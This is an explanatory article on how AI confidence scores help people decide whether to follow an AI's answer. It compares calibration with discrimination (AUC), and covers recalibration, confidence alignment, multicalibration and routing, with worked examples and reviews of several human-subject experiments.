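Resolution and AUC both describe discrimination, but resolution ignores direction, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out. An AI that assigned 0% confidence to all its correct predictions and 100% to all its wrong ones would have the highest possible resolution and an AUC of 0.

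### Two AIs that are both right 75% of the time

Suppose two AIs are each right 75% of the time. One gives every prediction a score of 75%. The other gives a score of 99% when it is right and 98% when it is wrong.

| | Always 75% | 99% when right, 98% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | about 25 points |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.240 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
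| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.240 |

The first AI is perfectly calibrated, but its score only repeats its overall accuracy and gives no reason to doubt one prediction more than another. The second AI does worse on both the ECE and the Brier score, yet someone who had learned that it is right at 99% and wrong at 98% would never have to accept a wrong prediction. With two possible answers, they could choose the opposite answer at 98% and always be right. A new user would probably see two nearly identical scores and follow the AI at both.

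The first AI is less artificial than it looks. Manokhin compared 21 classifiers on 30 prediction tasks, one of which simply gave the average rate of positive cases as its probability every time. It ranked best of all on calibration and last on discrimination. (Manokhin used the usual machine-learning AUC, but a constant score fails on either version.)

### What relabelling can repair

Builders can often calibrate a score without changing the model. They collect predictions on cases with known answers, check how often the AI was right at each score, and relabel each score to match that rate.

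Take the earlier AI that was right 90% of the time in one half of the cases and 60% in the other, and suppose that it displays 99% and 90%. Its ECE is

$$0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 30 = 19.5$$

percentage points. Relabelling 99% as 90%, and 90% as 60%, brings that to zero. The AUC is 0.70 both before and after, because the relabelling never changes which of two predictions has the higher score.

The same is true of any strictly increasing function $h$. If $c_1 > c_0$, then $h(c_1) > h(c_0)$, so every comparison that the AUC counts comes out as before. *proxymate* (2026) gives this as a short proof that such relabelling cannot improve discrimination. A common method called Platt scaling works this way:

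$$h(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot \text{logit}(c) + b)}}, \qquad \text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The builder chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the known answers, and $h$ preserves the order as long as $a$ is positive. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests Platt scaling on seven language models. Calibration error fell by a factor of 5 to 11 for four of them and by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1 for the other three, which were already better calibrated. No model's AUC changed by more than 0.003. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) shows that relabelling can improve only the reliability part of Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score.

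Some ways of improving calibration make discrimination worse. Relabelling can do this by giving different scores the same value. In the extreme case, every prediction is labelled 75%, and the score can't distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. Training methods that usually improve calibration can also reduce discrimination. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) tested two such methods, and on one image task they lowered the AUC by 3.8 and 9.1 percentage points.

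Relabelling also works only for cases like those used to fit it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that current language models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but underconfident on easy ones. A single correction fitted to a mixture of easy and hard questions could therefore leave the scores wrong on both. A stricter condition called multicalibration addresses this problem. In *Pinocchio* (2026), recalibration restored the calibration of language-model scores on unfamiliar subjects but did not recover the discrimination they had lost there. Recovering discrimination takes new information, such as from a better model or a different way of estimating the model's confidence.

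### How much better discrimination is worth

Li and Steyvers worked out how much a person could gain from a score with better discrimination. They assume that the logits of the scores follow a bell curve, with average $\mu_1$ for correct predictions, a lower average $\mu_0$ for wrong ones, and the same spread $\sigma$ for both. The distance between the curves then determines the AUC:

$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

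As before, $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $x$. If the AI's accuracy is $\theta$ and the person is right with probability $c_h$, the switch-point, above which the person should take the AI's answer, satisfies

$$\text{logit}(c^*) = \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_0}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2\left[\text{logit}(c_h) - \text{logit}(\theta)\right]}{\mu_1 - \mu_0}$$

If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the second term vanishes and the switch-point lies halfway between the two averages. A more accurate person should demand a higher score before giving way. Someone who follows this rule perfectly has an accuracy of

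$$c_h\left[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\right] + \theta\left[1 - \Phi(r)\right]$$

$$r = \frac{\text{logit}(c_h) - \text{logit}(\theta)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

$\Phi(r)$ is the share of the AI's correct predictions that fall below the switch-point, and $\Phi(r+d)$ is the share of its wrong predictions that do. The averages $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ now matter only through the distance between them. So calibration makes no difference to this ideal user, who already knows how likely the AI is to be correct at each score.

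If a person is right 55% of the time and an AI is right 66% of the time, with an AUC of 0.89, then $d$ is 1.73 and $r$ is −1.13. About 13% of the AI's correct predictions and 73% of its wrong ones therefore fall below the switch-point. The person keeps their own answer in those cases, which are 33% of the total, and is right in 55% of them. This contributes 18 percentage points to joint accuracy. The AI's correct predictions above the switch-point contribute another 58, for a total of 76%.

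Li and Steyvers then ran an experiment with 110 people. Each trial showed a three-second animation of moving dots in four colours, and participants had to say which colour had the most dots. They answered, rated their own confidence, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and answered again. They learned the correct colour after each trial. Each participant completed 100 trials with one of five simulated AIs.

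The last column of the table gives the formula's prediction for a person who is right 55% of the time, the average before advice.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | Person before advice | Team | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

Better discrimination made people more accurate even though the AI was no better at the task (p < .001). With the most discriminating score, the human-AI team was 12 points more accurate than the AI alone, which was 66% accurate. According to the formula, raising the AUC from 0.50 to 0.99 should have added 16 points, and people gained 11. That is a good result for crowdworkers whose only training was the trials, though feedback on 100 nearly identical problems is about as good a chance as anyone gets to learn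 what a score means.

The AI with 55% accuracy helped people as much as the best of the others, and significantly more than the three AIs that were more accurate but had lower AUCs. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion. Builders probably won't often have to choose between accuracy and discrimination, because the two usually rise together. Their correlation was 0.84 across 102 versions of open language models on a reading test and 0.90 across 20 image classifiers.

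Every group in this experiment saw a score. The group with an AUC of 0.50 is the closest to a control group without one, since its score carried no information, but a useless score may be worse than none if people act on it. The experiment therefore shows that a discriminating score is better than an undiscriminating one, but it doesn't test whether displaying a score is better than displaying none.

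### Why real scores are worth less

The two AIs with an AUC of 0.99 had scores that separated right answers from wrong ones better than any sensible AI's could on this task. An AI choosing among four colours can be right 25% of the time by guessing, so it should never give an answer with a lower chance of being right. Under that constraint, the score with the highest AUC has two levels, one where the AI is always right and one where it is right 25% of the time. For an AI that is right 66% of the time overall, 55% of cases are at the first level, and the AUC is 0.91. For the AI with 55% accuracy, the highest possible AUC is 0.86. To reach 0.99, an AI has to keep giving answers that are almost certainly wrong according to its score.

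The limit is even lower when there are only two possible answers. An AI that is right 75% of the time can't have an AUC above 0.83. If the scores in the income experiment were calibrated, their even spread across five confidence bands implies an AUC of about 0.71.

The formula also assumes that the person is equally likely to be right whatever the AI's score. This was reasonable for the dots, because the winning colour always had 150 dots and the others had 100 each, so no trial was much harder than another. The researchers also chose the AI's accuracy and scores themselves. But the assumption ignores that the same cases can be hard for both the person and the AI, which is the main reason a low score is often little help.

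With an AUC of 0.99 and an AI that is right 66% of the time, the person in the formula keeps their own answer in 34% of cases, and the AI is wrong in nearly all of these. If these cases are also hard for the person, who does no better than guessing among four colours, their accuracy there is 25% instead of 55%. Team accuracy then falls from 82% to 72%, even though the score still separates the AI's right and wrong predictions almost perfectly.

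### Discrimination where the person and the AI disagree

A confidence score matters mainly when the person and the AI disagree. The AUC over all cases also includes cases where they agree, and those are often where the score separates correct from incorrect predictions best.

In the earlier example, the person and the AI were each right 95% of the time on easy cases and 55% of the time on hard ones. A score that displays those percentages is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.77. But when the person and the AI disagree, the AI is right half the time on both easy and hard cases, so the score's AUC among disagreements is exactly 0.5.

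The table compares this example with the two versions of the two-band example. In all three, the AI is right 75% of the time, its scores are calibrated, and there are two possible answers.

| AI's accuracy (high score / low score) | Person's accuracy (high / low) | AUC, all cases | AUC, agreements | AUC, disagreements | Best gain over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 55% | 95% / 55% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 points |
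| 90% / 60% | 75% / 55% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0 points |
| 90% / 60% | 75% / 70% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 5 points |

The score with the highest AUC over all cases does not help a person decide whether to believe the AI or themselves. The other two scores have the same overall AUC because they come from the same AI, but only the person in the last row can benefit from them.

An AUC above 0.5 among disagreements doesn't guarantee that showing the score will raise joint accuracy. In the middle row, the AI is right in 75% of the disagreements with a high score and 55% of those with a low score, so the person should side with the AI either way.

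Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, study how the mix of groups in a dataset affects AUC. The mix matters because AUC compares predictions across groups as well as within them. In one of their constructed examples, a score separates the two outcomes perfectly within each of two groups, but the groups use different ranges of the scale. The AUC is 1 within each group but 0.75 over an equal mix of the two.

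They also compared 35 measures of uncertainty on 11,019 answers from a language model. In 66 comparisons, one measure beat another on each of four question-answering tasks but lost to it when the tasks were mixed in certain proportions. They studied models without human partners, but cases where a person agrees with the AI and cases where they disagree also form a mixture, and its proportions change with each user. A score's published AUC is therefore weak evidence of how useful the score will be to a particular person.

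### An experiment on calibration that varied discrimination

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) report what looks like strong evidence that calibration matters. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw advice from a simulated AI with its confidence marked high, medium or low, and then answered again. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on trials with "calibrated" confidence and by 2 points on trials with "miscalibrated" confidence.

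Fregosi and colleagues called a trial calibrated if the advice was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Of the 20 puzzles, 8 were calibrated, 7 were miscalibrated, and the other 5 had medium-confidence advice.

But calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. A calibrated AI is wrong on four in ten of the predictions it scores at 60%, so a single wrong answer doesn't make the score faulty. The two sets of puzzles differ in discrimination, which depends on how confidence ranks individual right and wrong answers. In the first set, every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUC is 1. In the second set, the order is reversed, so the AUC is 0. Fregosi and colleagues come close to saying this when they equate miscalibrated scores with poor metacognitive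 sensitivity.

They report people's reactions as odds, which convert to percentages:

| | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person first wrong, AI right: person ends up right | 65% | 41% | 14% |
| Person first right, AI wrong: person ends up wrong | 32% | 7% | 12% |

People were nearly five times as likely to benefit from correct advice when it came with high rather than low confidence. They also gave up a correct answer much more often when wrong advice came with high confidence.

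A difference in the mix of right and wrong advice could also produce different gains, since people can learn more from a set with more right answers. The published confidence intervals allow a rough check. If they come from the standard formula, the squared standard error of the log odds is $1/n_1 + 1/n_0$, where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of cases with each outcome. Solving for these numbers suggests that the person was wrong and the AI right in about 460 of the 1,472 decisions in the calibrated set (31%) and about 590 of the 1,288 in the miscalibrated set (46%). The same method gives overall gains of about 19 and 1.5 points, close to the reported 20 and 2, so these estimates are probably roughly right.

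People therefore had more chances to improve with the miscalibrated set, but they took few of them because the correct advice came with low confidence. The mix of advice doesn't explain the gap, but the puzzles might explain part of it, since every participant saw the same ones in the same order with the same labels.

These counts also suggest that the AI was right on about four puzzles in each set. If so, its high-confidence advice was right about four times in seven and its low-confidence advice about four times in eight. Over the whole experiment, the labels were close to useless, yet people followed them closely. Fregosi and colleagues had no group that saw the advice without labels, so we don't know whether people would have done better that way.

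### When exaggerated confidence helps

Real users, unlike the ideal user in Li and Steyvers' formula, have to guess how reliable a score is, so its calibration can affect them. But a calibrated score doesn't always help them most. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) made people more accurate by exaggerating the AI's confidence.

Vodrahalli and colleagues had participants judge paintings, city photos, sarcastic comments and incomes, with two possible answers each time. The advice presented as an AI's was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated. The researchers used data from thousands of decisions to model how people respond to advice, then searched for the relabelling of the confidence scores that would give the best final answers. They allowed only relabellings that kept the AI's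 answer and preserved the order of the scores, so the AUC stayed the same. The resulting relabelling raised the displayed confidence, with a sharp jump even for the least certain predictions.

In the follow-up with British participants, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on city photos. With the American participants included, the improvement was significant (p = .009). Gains were larger on tasks where the advice was more accurate.

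As with the deceptive reviews, more trust helped because the advice was much more accurate than the people using it. The advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, while people in the earlier data were right 64% to 73% of the time before seeing it. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that their method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use. They also note that they didn't test experts or study how people adapt over time. Someone who keeps seeing confident advice fail may well stop believing it.

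Exaggerated confidence reduced the gain from AI help in an experiment where the AI's accuracy advantage over people was smaller. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people which of three American cities a photo showed. The AI was right 70% of the time, and people alone about 65%. The AI's displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People's accuracy rose by 11.9 points when the average matched the AI's 70% accuracy, but by only 6.5 points when it was 60% and 7.2 points when it was 80%.

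Li and colleagues call the middle AI well-calibrated, but they mean only that its average score equalled its accuracy. An AI that always displayed 70% and was right 70% of the time would also qualify. The experiment therefore shows that the general level of the scores matters to people who take them at face value, but it does not show how well the scores separated right predictions from wrong ones. Most people did take the scores at face value, as only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed that anything was wrong.

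### Warning people about a miscalibrated score

One remedy for people who can't see that a score is too high is to tell them, which Li and colleagues tried in a second experiment with another 126 people. Before ten practice photos, participants read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well-calibrated. They also learned the correct answer after each practice photo, and how accurate they and the AI had been overall.

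About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. For the overconfident AI, the consequences were:

| Overconfident AI | Without warning and feedback | With warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's predictions (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Adoption rate (their measure of switching) | 70% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People followed the AI far less, but their decisions were not significantly better (p = .62). They rejected more of its wrong advice, but also more of its right advice. Results with the underconfident AI were no better, with a gain of 7.0 points after the warning and 6.5 before.

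With 42 people in each group, the 95% interval for the warning's effect with the overconfident AI runs from a loss of about 2.4 points to a gain of about 4.0. The warning could therefore have helped modestly, but probably not enough to recover the 4.7 points that separated this AI from the well-calibrated one. The design can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback, and the comparison is less reliable because it is between two experiments rather than within one.

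The warning also made the score hard to use properly, because people had to lower every overconfident number by about ten points while trusting the AI's answers as much as before. Instead, they trusted the answers less too, although the AI was right 70% of the time in both experiments. Developers who have enough cases with known answers can correct the score before displaying it.

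## Scores for people who know something the model does not

Developers usually correct a score so that it is right on average over all cases. But a person with private knowledge about a case may know that it isn't average. Such knowledge should let people improve on an AI, which is why Zhang and colleagues hid an attribute from their model. However, even a perfectly calibrated score can be badly wrong for the cases that such a person thinks likely, and wrong in the other direction for the cases they think unlikely.

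### A calibrated score that misleads a doctor

Suppose a doctor has to decide which patients have a certain disease. The AI sees only a blood test, and the doctor goes by whether the patient is in pain. The disease usually causes either an abnormal test or pain, while a harmless infection often causes both.

In this section, the AI's score is its probability that the answer is "yes", and the person's confidence is also confidence in "yes". An AI score of 0.4 therefore means the AI predicts "no" with 60% confidence. The table uses invented numbers to show the share of patients who have the disease for each combination of AI score and human confidence. Each of the four combinations covers a quarter of the patients.

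| | Doctor's confidence low (no pain) | Doctor's confidence high (pain) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score 0.4 | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| AI's score 0.6 | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| Average | 42.5% | 57.5% | |

The AI's score is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of patients with a score of 0.4 have the disease and 60% of those with a score of 0.6 do. The doctor's confidence is informative too. Alone, the AI would be right 60% of the time and the doctor 57.5%.

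The best policy is to say "yes" wherever more than half of the patients have the disease, which gives an accuracy of

$$\frac{90 + 70 + 75 + 55}{4} = 72.5\%$$

But when the AI's score is 0.6, this policy requires the doctor to say "yes" if they doubt that the patient is ill and "no" if they are confident that the patient is ill. Hardly anyone who took both judgements at face value would do that.

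A policy is *monotone* if more confidence never turns a "yes" into a "no". A doctor who treats a patient when both they and the AI are 70% confident would also treat if both were 80% confident and nothing else had changed. The best monotone policy in the example is to say "yes" unless both the AI and the doctor lean towards "no":

$$\frac{90 + 70 + 75 + 45}{4} = 70\%$$

The contradictory cases reduce the doctor's gain over the AI alone from a possible 12.5 points to 10. The doctor achieves this gain even though the AI is 60% confident in every prediction, which gives its confidence score an AUC of 0.5. All the information about when to overrule the AI therefore comes from the doctor.

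The doctor still has to find the right monotone policy. Saying "yes" only when both lean towards "yes" would be right 47.5% of the time, worse than either of them alone, even though it seems equally sensible. Knowing how accurate each of them is, or even that both are calibrated, doesn't help the doctor choose.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a general result of this kind for fixed rules that turn the calibrated probabilities of two or more predictors into a yes-or-no answer. Unless a rule essentially always follows the same predictor, it will do worse than the least accurate one in some situations. The only safe exception is to follow a different predictor when that predictor is completely certain. Even a calibrated 95% can be far from the true rate once the other predictor's opinion is known, so Peng and colleagues conclude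 that guarantees require data on how the predictors behave together.

### Confidence alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, identified the property that the doctor's score lacks. Confidence alignment means that the outcome never becomes less likely as the AI's and the person's confidence in it both rise. If $b$ is the AI's score and $h$ the person's confidence, then whenever $h \le h'$ and $b \le b'$,

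$$P(Y = 1 \mid h, b) \le P(Y = 1 \mid h', b')$$

The maximum alignment error (MAE) is the largest violation of this condition:

$$\text{MAE} = \max_{h \le h',\; b \le b'} \left[P(Y = 1 \mid h, b) - P(Y = 1 \mid h', b')\right]$$

In the doctor's table, at a score of 0.6, the rate falls from 75% to 45% as the doctor becomes more confident, so the MAE is 0.30. The right-hand column has a smaller violation of 0.25.

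Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that calibration doesn't guarantee alignment. There are infinitely many decision problems in which the AI's score is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence rises with the true rate, yet every monotone policy does worse than the best policy. This can happen even if the score is the best possible estimate from the information the AI has, so training a better model on the same information wouldn't necessarily help. The proof uses stylised examples and doesn't establish how common such problems are, though a single contradictory pair of cases can be enough to cause this shortfall.

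They also prove that if alignment is perfect, some monotone policy is as good as any other policy, and that if no violation is larger than $\alpha$, some monotone policy is nearly as good as the best one. When the payoff is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their bound on the loss simplifies to $2.5\alpha$.

The bound can be very loose. For the doctor, it allows a loss of 75 percentage points, but the actual loss is 2.5. A violation reduces accuracy only if the two rates lie on opposite sides of 50%, because otherwise the best answer is the same for both. If the rates at a score of 0.6 were 65% and 55% instead of 75% and 45%, the scores would still be misaligned, but the best policy would be monotone. A large MAE therefore suggests that people may be losing accuracy, but it is a poor measure of how much they lose.

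### Alignment in four real tasks

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for these effects in 15,063 existing answers from 471 Americans. The four tasks involved paintings, sarcastic comments, city photos and incomes. People became more confident in an answer as the AI's score for it rose, whatever their own first opinion, so they behaved roughly as a monotone policy requires.

Measured by the usual machine-learning AUC, people with AI advice did better than the AI alone only on the city photos, where alignment was best. That fits the theory, but the other tasks fit it less well. Alignment was by far the worst on incomes, with an MAE of 0.298, yet people with advice almost matched the AI, scoring 79.9% to its 80.0%. On paintings the MAE was only 0.058, but they scored 4.7 points below the AI.

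The alignment estimates are also fragile. Each task had only about 32 different cases, and the analysis divided the AI's scores into eight levels. That leaves an average of four cases per level, so one odd painting could create or hide a violation. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution because the data compare different tasks and don't show what happens when alignment improves on the same task.

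### Recalibrating within levels of the person's confidence

The doctor's problem would disappear if the AI's score took the doctor's own confidence into account. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose doing this through multicalibration, which means calibrating a score within each of several groups as well as overall. Other researchers had introduced multicalibration to make predictions fair to different groups of people. Here, each group consists of the cases in which the decision-maker has a similar level of confidence.

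The person first states how confident they are. The system then displays how often the answer was "yes" in past cases where people were equally confident and the AI's score was similar. For patients the doctor thinks are unlikely to be ill, it would replace a score of 0.4 with 0.10 and 0.6 with 0.75. For the other patients, it would replace 0.4 with 0.70 and 0.6 with 0.45. The doctor could then say "yes" whenever the displayed score is above 0.5 and be right 72.5% of the time.

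If the displayed score equals the true rate at every level of the person's confidence, a higher score always means a higher rate, so the score is aligned. If the score is calibrated only to within $\alpha/2$ in every group, violations of alignment stay within $\alpha$.

Because multicalibration also uses the person's confidence, it can improve discrimination, unlike ordinary relabelling. In the example, it reverses the order of the scores for patients in pain.

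The doctor then has no reason to overrule the AI, because the recalibrated score already includes everything their stated confidence could add. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* similarly argues that full multicalibration makes the combined prediction effectively the same as the model's. The team would beat the original AI by 12.5 points but only tie with the recalibrated score. The original AI seems the fairer comparison, since the recalibrated score doesn't exist until the doctor has given an opinion.

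Multicalibration requires records of people's confidence alongside the true outcomes. More confidence levels require more records. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many records, according to the guarantee that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez give for one method. People also have to report their confidence accurately and keep using each confidence level to mean the same thing.

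The display itself may cause that last condition to fail. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer, first with the correct answers as feedback and then with predictions from a model that was 94% accurate. In a final test without the AI, people who had seen overcautious probabilities, deliberately left unaltered, gave fewer extreme answers than before. Their calibration error, measured by the reliability part of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. People who had seen well-calibrated probabilities hardly changed. If a display changes what people mean by "90% sure", a developer who has recalibrated the score for people's old confidence levels will have to recalibrate it again.

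### An experiment with playing cards

In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people for an online card game designed to vary alignment within a single task. In each of the 24 rounds, the participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The game picked a card at random from the pile, and the participant guessed its colour and stated how likely it was to be red. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. A correct final guess won a point, worth 12 pence, and a wrong one lost a point.

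The AI was calibrated by design. For each score, there were two piles, one redder than the score implied and one less red by the same amount. The researchers varied alignment by changing which 21 cards people saw. In one group, the redder pile tended to look less red than it was and the other pile redder, so for a given AI score, people were more confident of red when the pile was actually less red. A second group saw an unbiased sample, and a third saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the piles.

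A fourth group saw cards selected in the same way as the low-alignment group's, but with a multicalibrated score. The researchers had fitted this score to data from another 302 people, using four levels of confidence and five bins of AI scores within each level.

The middle column below is an estimate for one example, in which 45 of the pile's cards (69%) are red and the AI score is somewhat below 69%.

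| Group | Red cards a person would typically see, out of 21 | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Low alignment | about 9 | 0.20 |
| Unbiased sample | 14 or 15 | 0.06 |
| Exaggerated difference | 18 or 19 | 0.10 |
| Low alignment, multicalibrated score | about 9 | 0.12 |

The study measured how often people's final guess matched the best guess, which is the more common colour in the pile. When their first guess was not the best one, people in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the low-alignment group. When their first guess was already the best one, they ended up with it 1 or 2 points less often. Better alignment therefore seems to have helped people correct mistakes while doing little harm when they started with the best guess.

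But the steering also changed the quality of people's evidence. With the example pile, someone in the low-alignment group would see mostly black cards from a pile that was mostly red. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tried to account for this by analysing right and wrong first guesses separately. The groups still aren't fully comparable, because people in different groups guessed wrong on different piles. In the better-aligned groups, the AI also disagreed with people's first guesses across a wider range of confidence levels, which gave it more chances to correct them. Some of the 15 points may therefore reflect fewer errors shared by people and the AI.

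An analysis in an appendix to the preprint also supports this. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) calculated the best accuracy a monotone policy could have achieved in each group. It barely differed between groups, while the accuracy of people's actual guesses differed more. The limit that misalignment places on monotone policies therefore can't explain most of the difference in people's accuracy. Alignment may still have made the AI's advice easier to use.

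The multicalibrated group is a cleaner test because only the score changed. People with the new score matched the best guess about 2 percentage points more often, whether their first guess was right or wrong. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess was right but weak when it was wrong (odds of about 2.6 to 1 in favour of an improvement). Multicalibration corrected only part of the misalignment, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect more data or finer bins to produce a larger gain.

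When people match the best guess two points more often, their accuracy rises by less than two points, because even the best guess is sometimes wrong. In the example pile it is wrong 31% of the time, so changing from black to red raises the chance of being right by 38 points, from 31% to 69%. If the extra matches were spread evenly over all the piles, accuracy would rise by roughly one point. The main tests also didn't measure whether people became more accurate than the AI alone. Every group saw a score, so the experiment can't show whether displaying one was better than displaying none.

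### Fewer things to learn

Alignment might help more over time, by making good decisions easier to learn. Four levels of personal confidence and ten AI scores make 40 combinations, and without alignment, learning the right answer for one may not help much with the next. With perfect alignment, a person needs to learn only four thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence, that mark how high the AI's score must be before they should say "yes".

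Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, work out how much this could save. They measure regret, the total payoff a learner loses over $T$ decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. With $|\mathcal{H}|$ levels of personal confidence and $|\mathcal{B}|$ AI scores, regret in the worst case grows at least as fast as

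$$\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}| \cdot |\mathcal{B}| \cdot T}$$

Under perfect alignment, their algorithm keeps it to the order of

$$\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}| \cdot T \log T}$$

which doesn't depend on the number of AI scores.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues then ran learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for thresholds lost less than one that treated every combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was the income task, where the true rate didn't rise steadily with the AI's score. These algorithms remember every past case, so the results show that alignment makes the problem easier, but not that people would learn faster.

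### Information the system cannot observe

Multicalibration can use a person's private knowledge only through the confidence they state. A system that must decide in advance whether the person or the AI should handle a case has even less information. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* proves that such a system cannot, in general, match an ideal rule that also sees the person's private information.

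Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time on a set of cases that all look the same to the system. In a quarter of them, the patient has told the doctor something important, and the doctor is right 95% of the time. In the rest, the doctor is right 55% of the time. The doctor's average is

$$0.25 \times 95 + 0.75 \times 55 = 65\%$$

so the system's best choice is to give every case to the AI, for an accuracy of 70%. If the AI is equally accurate in both kinds of case, someone who knew which patients had spoken up could reach

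$$0.25 \times 95 + 0.75 \times 70 = 76.25\%$$

No amount of data about the visible features would recover the missing 6.25 points. According to the proof, this loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes who is more likely to be right. For example, if the doctor were right 68% of the time with the extra information and 60% without it, giving every case to the AI would lose no accuracy.

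Hidden information is less of an obstacle when a system combines the person's answer with the AI's, because the answer reflects some of what the person knows. But a "yes" from a doctor who is nearly certain looks the same as a "yes" from one who is guessing. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* proves that, under fairly general conditions, the combined prediction therefore isn't calibrated for the distinctions the doctor can make. Asking for the doctor's confidence recovers some of these distinctions. Even then, if the AI can't tell two patients apart and the doctor is equally confident about both, they will get the same score, even if the doctor's reasons are very different.

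## What people do with a score and what a fixed rule does with it

In several experiments, people and a fixed rule used the same AI confidence score, and the rule often did better. One might expect a doctor to get more out of the score than a rule could, because a doctor usually knows things about a patient that an AI system can't observe.

If a displayed score doesn't improve a team's decisions, there are two possible reasons. The score may contain no information that could have improved them, or it may contain such information and the person didn't use it. A fixed rule can help to tell these apart. The simplest one is routing, which means taking the AI's answer when its score is above a threshold $T$ and the person's answer otherwise. Compared with the AI alone, routing changes accuracy by

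$$P(c_m \le T) \cdot \left[\text{person's accuracy} - \text{AI's accuracy}\right]$$

where $c_m$ is the AI's score and both accuracies are for cases at or below the threshold.

The score contains useful information if routing cases by it beats the AI alone, and it may still be useful if routing fails, because a more elaborate rule might succeed. In the income experiment, people were less accurate than the AI in every confidence band, so routing by any threshold on the score would not have beaten the AI.

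### Routing doubtful sentences to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing at Google DeepMind on the task of judging whether single sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were factually accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users, and three trained fact-checkers had voted on the correct label for each.

The AI fact-checker was a language model that split a sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining outputs that gave this verdict, and it was fairly well calibrated.

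The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers without any help were right 75.1% of the time individually, and a majority vote among them was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the vote, which is also below the AI.)

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, however, the vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the vote for just those sentences therefore adds

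$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) = 0.146 \times 10.8 \approx 1.6$$

percentage points, which raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain was statistically significant (p = .012). Giving people 280 sentences at random would have cost about one point, so the score clearly helped to choose the right ones.

People also found the AI's doubtful sentences harder than the rest, but by a much smaller margin. The overall figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences the AI was right about 92% of the time and the vote about 82%. On the doubtful sentences, the AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower and the vote's about 11 points lower.

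The 1.6-point gain probably overstates the benefit a little. It relies on an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, while most decision aids advise one person. Individual workers in the next round were right on 67.3% of the doubtful sentences, and at that accuracy the gain would have been about one point. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences. The threshold still worked when more practised workers rated the sentences again, with a combined accuracy of 90.3%, but this doesn't show that it would work on new sentences.

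### What helped people with the doubtful sentences

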